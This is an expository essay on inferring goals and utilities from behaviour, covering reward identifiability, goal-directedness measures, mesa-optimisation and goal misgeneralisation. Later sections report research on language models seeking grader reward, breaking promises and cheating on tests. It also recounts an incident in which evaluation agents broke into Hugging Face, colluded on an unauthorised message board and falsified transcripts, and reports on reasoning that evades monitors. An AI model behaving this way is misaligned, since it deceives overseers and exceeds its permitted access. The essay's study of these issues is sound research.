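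Under the 1999 theory, the shaped and original rewards for the hub express the same utility because they rank all histories that start there in the same order. The only ambiguity is how that utility is divided into rewards. The zero reward differs because it ranks all histories equally.

Observing a device while it learns may not remove the ambiguity. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaped rewards with one that receives the original rewards but starts with different estimates. If the second learner's estimates start higher by the potential of each state, both learners make the same updates throughout. In the hub example, suppose the first learner's estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. After one direct delivery, its estimate for that route rises from 0 to 0.2, while the second learner's rises from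 2 to 2.2. The gap of 2 is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the choices of a learner that uses the bar agents' exponential rule. A record of the two devices' choices therefore couldn't distinguish them, even though they store different reward functions.

### What different kinds of data can determine

An observer may see more than a device's best actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data leaves open, given unlimited data from one known environment:

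| Data | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Exact choice probabilities of a device that picks by an exponential rule with a known temperature | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average |
| Exact total reward of every possible history | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards for moves that can never happen |
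| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of history | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |
| Comparisons with random errors that follow an exponential rule | Only rewards for impossible moves |

Comparisons with errors reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose one stretch of history is worth 1 and another is worth either 2 or 5. A perfect judge always chooses the second in both cases. A judge who makes errors by the exponential rule, at a temperature of 1, chooses the second 73% of the time if it is worth 2 and 98% of the time if it is worth 5. An observer can therefore work out the size of the gap from the error rate, but only if they know the rule behind the errors. Skalse and colleagues point out that real people rarely follow such rules exactly.

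The remaining ambiguity often doesn't matter. An engineer who wants to copy the best policy in the same network can use any reward function that makes the same actions best. But the choice of reward function can matter when the network changes. Suppose packets sent through B arrive early half the time and late half the time, while A is always worth 0. If an early arrival is worth 2 and a late one 0, B is worth 1 on average. If an early arrival is worth −8 and a late one 10, B is also worth 1, so a router would choose B just as often with either reward function. After an upgrade, 90% of packets sent through B arrive early. B is now worth 1.8 by the first reward function and −6.2 by the second, so a router using the second would send packets through A.

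Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the upgrade changes how likely an action's results are. The inferred reward function could then give that action any value. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. Observing the router in both networks would narrow the possibilities, as in the experiments in the previous section.

### Maximisers, minimisers and rule-followers

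These results assume that the observer knows how the device turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees the policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

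Many pairs always fit. If router X uses B every time, three of them are:

| Description of X | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 0 | 1 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perfect minimiser | 0 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent rule-follower | 0 | 0 | Picks B whatever the rewards are |

Someone who wanted to increase X's reward would get conflicting advice. They should leave a maximiser alone but make a minimiser use A. Nothing they did would matter to a rule-follower.

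Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much a helper could lose by not knowing the reward function. Suppose the helper has to choose a route for X, and the rewards could be anything from −1 to 1. If the helper chooses the wrong route, X could get −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The helper can limit the expected loss to 1, half the worst case, by tossing a coin, but no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss.

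More experiments can't settle the question, because π already covers what the device would do in every situation. If an engineer changes the costs, a maximiser, a perfect minimiser of the opposite utility, and a rule-follower with a table of routes for every set of costs all respond in the same way.

This ambiguity doesn't matter to an analyst who only needs a personal utility, but it does matter to anyone who wants to infer a private one from behaviour.

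### Why simplicity might not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would give the wrong answer here. Like Kosoy, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program.

Suppose the shortest program that produces X's behaviour in all situations is 1,000 bits long. Adding "follow this program whatever the reward is" might take another 20 bits, so describing X as a rule-follower takes about 1,020 bits. Any other pair of planner and reward that fits X's behaviour also gives a program that produces it, so the pair can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits. The rule-follower description is therefore always close to the simplest one. The same is true of describing X as a maximiser whose reward is 1 for whatever the program does and 0 for everything else.

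It is also hard to rule out that the device is minimising its reward. If a planner p and a reward function R fit the behaviour, then −R fits equally well when paired with a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. This second pair is only slightly longer to describe.

Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that, at least for humans, the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these. They argue that it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description would have to separate this effect from a real liking for the goods, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds.

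This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. The shortest program for a device's behaviour might consist of the reasonable planner and reward. A router that scores each route and picks the best could have a very short program, while a table of its choices in every situation would be huge. The rule-follower description would then contain the reasonable pair plus 20 unnecessary bits. If each extra bit halves the probability of a description, the rule-follower description is about a million times less likely than the reasonable pair.

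A further objection is that the same reasoning would count against physics. A law could describe the universe by listing everything that happens, starting from an empty void. The shortest version of this list would be nearly as short as any other description. Yet physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature.

These replies work better against the rule-follower than against the minimiser. A reversed pair might need only a few extra bits, and the programming language can determine which of the two is reversed. In a language with a basic command for picking the smallest number, the minimiser could have the shorter program. Counting running time doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the rule-follower takes about as long to run as the original behaviour, and that one can write the other two pairs to run in about the same time.

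The simplest program for a person's behaviour might also not divide into a planner and a reward. Choosing the simplest program could then help us predict the behaviour but not work out what the person wants.

### Assumptions about competence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour. They call these assumptions "normative" because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. Wolpert's premise that better information doesn't make a device's choices worse has a similar role. It excludes the perfect minimiser, because better information makes that device's choices worse by its own utility, but it doesn't exclude the rule-follower.

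In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Her call fits more than one utility. She might want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is stronger.

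Two short programs would lead to the same call. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would know which goal Alice had, as long as the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represented that. This condition is easy to check in a program with a known author, but hard to check in a brain. (In practice, seeing Alice play when she knew Bob's cards would also help, but only with some assumptions about her competence.)

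The 1999 definition of a private utility uses the same kind of evidence. It excludes the rule-follower, which stores no utility. It also excludes the perfect minimiser, because the program has to try to increase the utility.

### Agents and devices

Instead of looking for the right utility, an observer can ask whether any utility describes the behaviour better than a simple mechanical rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, answer this with Bayes' rule. They use "device" for a system that one describes by its responses to inputs, and "agent" for one that one describes by a goal. If the two descriptions are equally likely at the start, then

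P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over many possible mechanical rules. Both averages allow for mistakes. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and the formula averages over all ε from 0 to 1.

Suppose router X sends ten packets through B, which is always the cheapest route, and low cost is the only goal we consider. If X is pursuing that goal, the probability of ten correct choices, averaged over all ε, is 1/11. A mechanical rule that uses B with some fixed probability, averaged over all such probabilities, also gives 1/11. Both explanations fit the behaviour equally well, so the verdict is 50%, and more such packets would not change it.

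Now suppose the best route depends on router Y, which uses B five times and C five times, and X makes the best choice each time. The probability of X's choices under the goal is still 1/11. A mechanical rule needs a separate habit for each of Y's choices. Five identical picks have an average probability of 1/6, so the two habits together give 1/36. The probability that X is an agent rises to 77%, because the same goal covers both situations while the list of habits gets longer. If all ten packets had involved different situations, the mechanical rule would have given 1/1,024, and the probability that X is an agent would have been 99%.

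Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons. The mechanical rules chose a move from what was directly in front of the triangle and its last move. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the path, so a lower score means a better explanation:

| Path | Mechanical score | Goal score |
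|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path to a balloon, the difference of about 6.9 makes the odds roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The winding path also looks like an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and a mechanical rule would have to be complicated. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The goal score was 30.3 if the agent could change its goal on the way and 92.1 if it could not. The mechanical rule scored 64.5.

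The result depends on which goals and rules the observer includes. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, although one might say that the wall-following triangle wants to do this. When there are only two actions, a system that always avoids a goal scores exactly as well as one that always pursues it, because the average over ε includes an agent that always makes the wrong choice. The method therefore doesn't exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's perfect minimiser.

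If the observer considers every possible program as a mechanical rule, one of those programs will contain instructions for finding the best actions for any goal. The mechanical description of an agent is therefore never longer than the description of its goal by more than the length of those instructions, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour describing a system as an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time, but the agents' planning time is not penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal's description. They accept that the result is partly subjective, because it depends on the observer's knowledge and computing power.

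A high probability of being an agent also does not show that a system has a private utility. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that picks moves in the board game Go. The network plays well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a long list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The goal describes the network well whether or not anything inside it represents winning.

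Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check whether a system's internal state changes consistently with beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. Because this check examines the system's internal state, rather than comparing how well two descriptions predict behaviour, it is closer to looking for a private utility. But the observer supplies the goal, so a system can pass the check without storing the goal anywhere.

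### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much a utility helps to predict a system's choices compared with guessing at random. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG(U) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(D) − log(1/n))]

The sum covers all of the system's decisions D, each with n options, and E is the average over what the system actually does. π_β(D) is the probability that an imaginary agent pursuing U would make the same choice as the system. For a single decision, this agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β is the agent's level of competence and the inverse of the bar agents' temperature. The measure uses whichever β gives the best predictions of the system's choices.

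In their example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. If the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, the best value of β is log 2, which makes the imaginary agent go the right way 80% of the time too. The average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. Other mice would score as follows:

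| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that neither result is likely to be an accident. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any system that does worse than random. That version would give the cheese-avoiding mouse −0.69, but it assumes that a system doing worse than random isn't pursuing the utility. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can't justify that assumption.

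Adding a constant to a utility or multiplying it by any number except zero leaves MEG unchanged, because β adjusts to the new scale. A constant utility doesn't help predict anything, so its MEG is 0, unlike its intelligence score. To exclude utilities made to fit the behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let the analyst define utilities over something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up.

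If the analyst doesn't know the utility, MEG can be calculated as the highest score over a class of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where wind could push an agent towards a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. MEG for the true reward fell as the goal got easier to reach, since success was weaker evidence of trying. But the highest score over all utilities in the class stayed high. The agents went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did.

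A system can also look more strongly directed at a means than at its end. Suppose the mouse's choices affect the cheese only through the mouse's position, and each score is the highest over all utilities of that kind. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse's score for position is then at least as high as its score for cheese. The measure therefore can't show that the mouse wants the cheese for its own sake. They suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from apparent goals that merely accompany them.

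MEG has other limits. It could be impractical to calculate for large systems, and the analyst has to be able to run different policies in the environment. The score also depends heavily on what the analyst chooses to measure, and it can be misleadingly low if a goal involves something the analyst hasn't thought of. Any deterministic system gets the highest possible score for its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A router with a fixed rule to use route B would also score 0.69 for low cost if B always had the lower cost of two routes, even though the router contains no utility.

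Rajcic and Søgaard add a case with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good as any other choice the mouse could make. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores this behaviour 0, which they interpret as no goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score possible here, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. The disagreement largely disappears if the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because the mouse might be looking for cheese even though its movements can't show it.

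The example with two mice shows a problem that is more serious for collectives. If the mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that sees its rival walk away must decide whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment, and methods that model both mice at once quickly become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. The bar agents avoid part of this problem because they don't model one another. An analyst could hold the other 167 agents' choices fixed and measure one agent's choice of night, though the answer would apply only to that week.

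### Separating goals from ability

A low score on a task can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good at reaching it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by measuring ability first. It then compares a language model's performance on the task with what the model could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A goal-directedness score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random. For example, a model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest possible tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

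This supplies some of the information about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing from behaviour. But the researchers give the model its task, so the method can test whether the model pursues a known goal, but the method can't discover an unknown one. It also assumes that the model uses its full ability in the capability tests. A model that held back in both those tests and the main task could still score 1.

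*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares language model agents with the best policy for reaching a goal in a grid. In larger grids and grids with more obstacles, the agents chose the best moves less often and their choices were more random. Distance from the goal mattered mainly in the larger grids. By a measure like MEG, the same agent would seem less goal-directed in a harder grid. A simpler explanation is that its goal stayed the same and finding the way became harder.

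## Whether trained networks adopt the reward they were trained on

A designer who deploys a utility writes it into the device, in a place the device's program already uses. To train a neural network on a reward, the designer instead puts the reward formula in a training program, which scores what the network does and adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. The formula stays in the training program, and the finished network may not represent it.

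A tiny network shows how little of the reward has to get in. Suppose router X has a single weight, θ, and uses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, change a weight after each action by

learning rate × reward × (rate at which the log-probability of the chosen action rises with the weight)

If X picks B when θ is 0, the last factor is 0.5. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises to 0.25, and X's probability of using B rises to 56%. If B keeps earning rewards and A earns nothing, X ends up using B almost every time. A bar agent stores estimates of its rewards, but this version of X acquires only a tendency to use B. A larger network might also develop a representation of costs, of reward or of some other goal. Finding out which of these it represents is much harder than reading a router's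 code.

### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. By their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

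Training is itself a search, through possible weights. If it produces a network that also searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser (from the Greek for "below"). They then need three terms where people often use one:

| Term | Meaning | Nearest idea in the 1999 theory |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | What training uses to select a network | The utility the designer hoped to deploy |
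| Mesa-objective | What the network uses to select its outputs | Private utility |
| Behavioural objective | What perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the network's behaviour | A personal utility chosen to fit |

Anything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, since a made-to-measure utility fits whatever it does. A network has a mesa-objective only if it searches, but the definition of a private utility doesn't require search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a network a coherent objective, though they consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

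Their main example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The base objective is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in training all the doors happen to be red. The agent might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. Nobody can tell which it has learned until it enters a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

Hubinger and colleagues don't spell this out, but as long as doors are the only red things in the training mazes, rewarding the agent for reaching red things would produce the same numbers in every episode as rewarding it for reaching doors. With the same random choices during training, it would also produce the same weights. The designer's choice between the two formulas therefore can't explain what the agent does when it meets a blue door. The explanation has to be in the network's structure, the training algorithm and the mazes.

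Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains with other goals, which can lead people to decide not to have children. They offer this only as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

This account leaves open that a network might adopt reward itself as its goal. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that it generally won't. Turner sees a reward as an event that strengthens whatever computations led up to it, not as a description of a goal.

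Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, rewarding it by pressing a button. Each reward strengthens the computations that were just active, which are about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would retrain the robot to care about something other than rubbish. In this respect it resembles Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which protects its present goal.

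Selecting networks for getting a lot of reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red things. Turner rejected the argument that such selection should favour networks that aim at reward, because the same reasoning would predict that evolution produced people who care mainly about spreading their genes. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner keeps trying all its options. A bar agent can do this because it has only seven nights to choose from, whereas a robot can't try everything in the world even once.

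*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion forum, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Other critics object that Turner's argument covers only model-free methods, which adjust a policy without predicting what its actions will lead to, though Turner had limited it to these methods. A program that plans by predicting the reward of each option and picking the highest has reward as its goal by construction, and that goal is a private utility by the 1999 definition. Much of this dispute is therefore about which kind of system matters. One commentator suggested separating what the training algorithm optimises from what the policy it produces optimises.

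Language models were a bigger problem for Turner's original argument, part of which was that a network will acquire other goals long before it can represent reward, much as people value their friends before they learn about the brain's reward system. A language model has already processed a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning starts. It may therefore already be able to reason about reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. Turner has accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, though still not the usual result of ordinary training.

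*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to expect trained networks to adopt the reward they were trained on. An automated process called the grader scores a model's outputs. Working out what the grader rewards helps a model score well in almost any training environment, whereas a goal such as putting rubbish in bins helps in only a few. Training may also be unable to remove this strategy, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader scores as well as one that does what its developers intended.

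A model that cheats by writing the expected answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, may be seeking reward or may just be trying to finish the task as it understood it, so evidence of cheating doesn't settle the matter. Turner's test is whether a system reliably prefers reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. In one Anthropic experiment, which led a Claude model by stages towards tampering with its own reward function, the model did so in well under 1% of trials. That supports Turner, but a system could pursue reward without ever tampering with it. And a system that chose reward over the finished task every time might still contain no representation of reward, since the test measures only choices.

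### The agents that ran past the coin

The first clear experiments on this used video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

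Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past obstacles as well as before, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

An agent that keeps running right will touch some coins by accident, so counting coins can mislead. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, which gives an idea of how often an agent gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

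When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The red-door argument predicts this, because the two formulas no longer produce the same updates once some levels give different rewards for the coin and for the end of the level.

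In another game, the agents had to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem 89% of the time, although the training rewards had not favoured colour over shape. A third game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the numbers, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys could no longer help them earn any reward.

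Langosco and colleagues tested their definition against the objection that these agents had no goal and were just repeating habits. They used Orseau and colleagues' comparison of goals and mechanical rules in a small grid where the calculation was feasible. A path to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as goal-directed and 30 as mechanical (lower is better), so by this measure it was almost certainly goal-directed. The path of an agent that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, scored 72 as goal-directed and 69 as mechanical, which gave it only a 7% probability of being goal-directed.

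The CoinRun agents were actor-critic learners like the one Kenton and colleagues analysed, so they also had two parts that could hold a goal: a critic that predicts reward and an actor that picks the moves. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its reward estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

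They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far, whereas an actor with the critic's goal would have stopped before the wall or come back. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

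Of the last two, the critic is the better candidate for a private utility, since it gives a number to each situation and the actor's training depends on those numbers. A learner made up of the actor, the critic and the training algorithm might therefore have a private utility that concerns the wall. But once training stops, the actor picks its moves without using the critic, so the critic's numbers no longer affect behaviour. For the actor alone, "move right" describes what it does, and a rule for moving right past obstacles would fit that behaviour as well as a stored goal would. Langosco and colleagues accept that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They showed that the actor hadn't adopted the reward, but not that it had adopted any other utility.

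### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Language models are harder to test because experimenters have no equivalent of the coin to move. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what the developers intend. Telling a model that the grader and the developers disagree isn't reliable, since the model may not believe it or may recognise that it is being tested.

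Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, change the model's beliefs by further training instead. For one of their comparisons, the procedure is:

1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good. In the programming language Python, for example, one can build a list with a loop or with a shorter expression called a comprehension.
2. Generate thousands of documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals, from a fictional world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. The documents describe these preferences but no model acting on them, because a model might simply imitate what it read.
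3. Train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

If the copies' choices differ in the direction the grader prefers, the grader's preference affects the model's choices more than users' preferences do. The documents must describe the two preferences as opposed, because in early trials, when they described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. One model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law in favour of comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

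To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that version, partly because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

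They then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages while OpenAI was training its model o3. This run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model increased between the first checkpoint and the last, whether the grader was set against users, the leadership or European law. The results of comparisons without the grader changed much less.

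Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
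|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint nearly always kept the promise when its documents said the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership in that fictional world wanted the task done, so it was not simply trying to finish the task. Højmark and colleagues measure such gaps in their coding comparisons in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of doing something, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gap in the table grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

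(Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises than it had originally, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. This affects both copies, so it matters less for the difference between them.)

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by only 15 points, up from 2. None of the documents mentioned the ways of cheating these models had learned.

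Højmark and colleagues caution that the result about o3 comes from a single training run and that most of the tasks were short. They add that training on the documents produces a new model, which might differ from the original in other ways. If a model shows no shift, the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted the beliefs.

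Samuel Marks and colleagues had used similar documents in 2025, in research on auditing language models for hidden objectives. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team gave a model beliefs about which outputs get high scores from reward models, the networks that score outputs in training, and the model's behaviour followed those beliefs. Such beliefs should change behaviour only if the model also tends to act on them, so the result is evidence of that tendency, but it doesn't locate a utility in the model.

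The same is true of the o3 experiments. Changing the information about the grader changes what the model does, so in the terms of Wolpert's 2003 theory, that information is part of the model's worldview. But the experiments don't show what function of the outcome the model is trying to increase. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek the grader's approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining that would change that goal. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking. By the 1999 definition, these would be two different private utilities, and only the first would be about reward.

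### Representations inside networks

Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from inside Anthropic's models. When a network processes text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called an activation. To test whether some piece of information can be read from the activations, researchers use a linear probe, which multiplies them by fitted weights and adds up the results. In steering, researchers add something to the activations, or subtract it, and see how the output changes.

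A monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Linear probes found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented training environments that were easier to cheat in differently from those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When researchers steered against the representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

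The steering result is the most informative of these. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but steering changed the model's behaviour, so this representation, or something closely tied to it, must help produce that behaviour.

A model that uses a representation of its grader meets only half of the 1999 definition of a private utility, because that representation need not rank outcomes. Router X relies on information about where Y's packet is, and corrupting that information would worsen X's routing, but the information is not X's utility. A model whose only goal was to help its users could also represent that something was grading it.

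Stronger evidence would be an internal quantity that rises and falls with what the grader would award, across many kinds of task. Researchers could then reverse the order of two outcomes on that quantity, without changing the model's other information, and see whether the model switched from one outcome to the other. This is the experiment on router X's stored weight for Y's packets, on a much larger scale. The results from the Claude models are weaker evidence than this. A network might also have no single such quantity, and instead rely on many separate habits that together earn a high reward.

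### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators sometimes have to infer a goal from a single incident rather than a designed experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal a benchmark's solutions. METR, which evaluates AI models, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced them.

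*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an investigation at OpenAI, totalling six days' work, in which METR took part. About 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The order of events counts against the first explanation. According to Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the report, the agents had a way to cheat on the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats. If they had only needed answers, they would have had little reason to continue. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the motive, as the investigators reconstructed it, was to understand how the scorer worked.

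This is a better description of what the agents did, but it may not fully explain why they did it. Understanding a scorer is equally useful to a system that wants a high score for its own sake, one that takes "finish the task" to mean "get the scorer to accept the result", and one that expects trouble if it fails. The investigators may therefore have identified a means rather than an end, a confusion that MacDermott and colleagues' measure also allows. A single incident cannot distinguish these three possibilities. Doing so would require varying what the agents believed about the scorer, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders.

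The agents' written reasoning provides evidence that their actions alone can't, but it is not always reliable. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were falsified. The agents also differed from one another, so no single motive can explain all 1,200, just as no single reward formula explained both the actor and the critic in CoinRun. A discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions "malicious".

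The motive the investigators inferred is closer to a personal utility than to a private one, because they assigned it from outside, based on what the agents did and wrote. But it must meet a harder requirement than the personal utilities in Wolpert and Tumer's theorems, because it has to explain why the agents kept going after the first four hours.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

Written reasoning is useful evidence of a goal only if the model has to write down the steps that lead to its choice. The UK AI Security Institute report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

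One of these properties is how much a model can work out without writing anything. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

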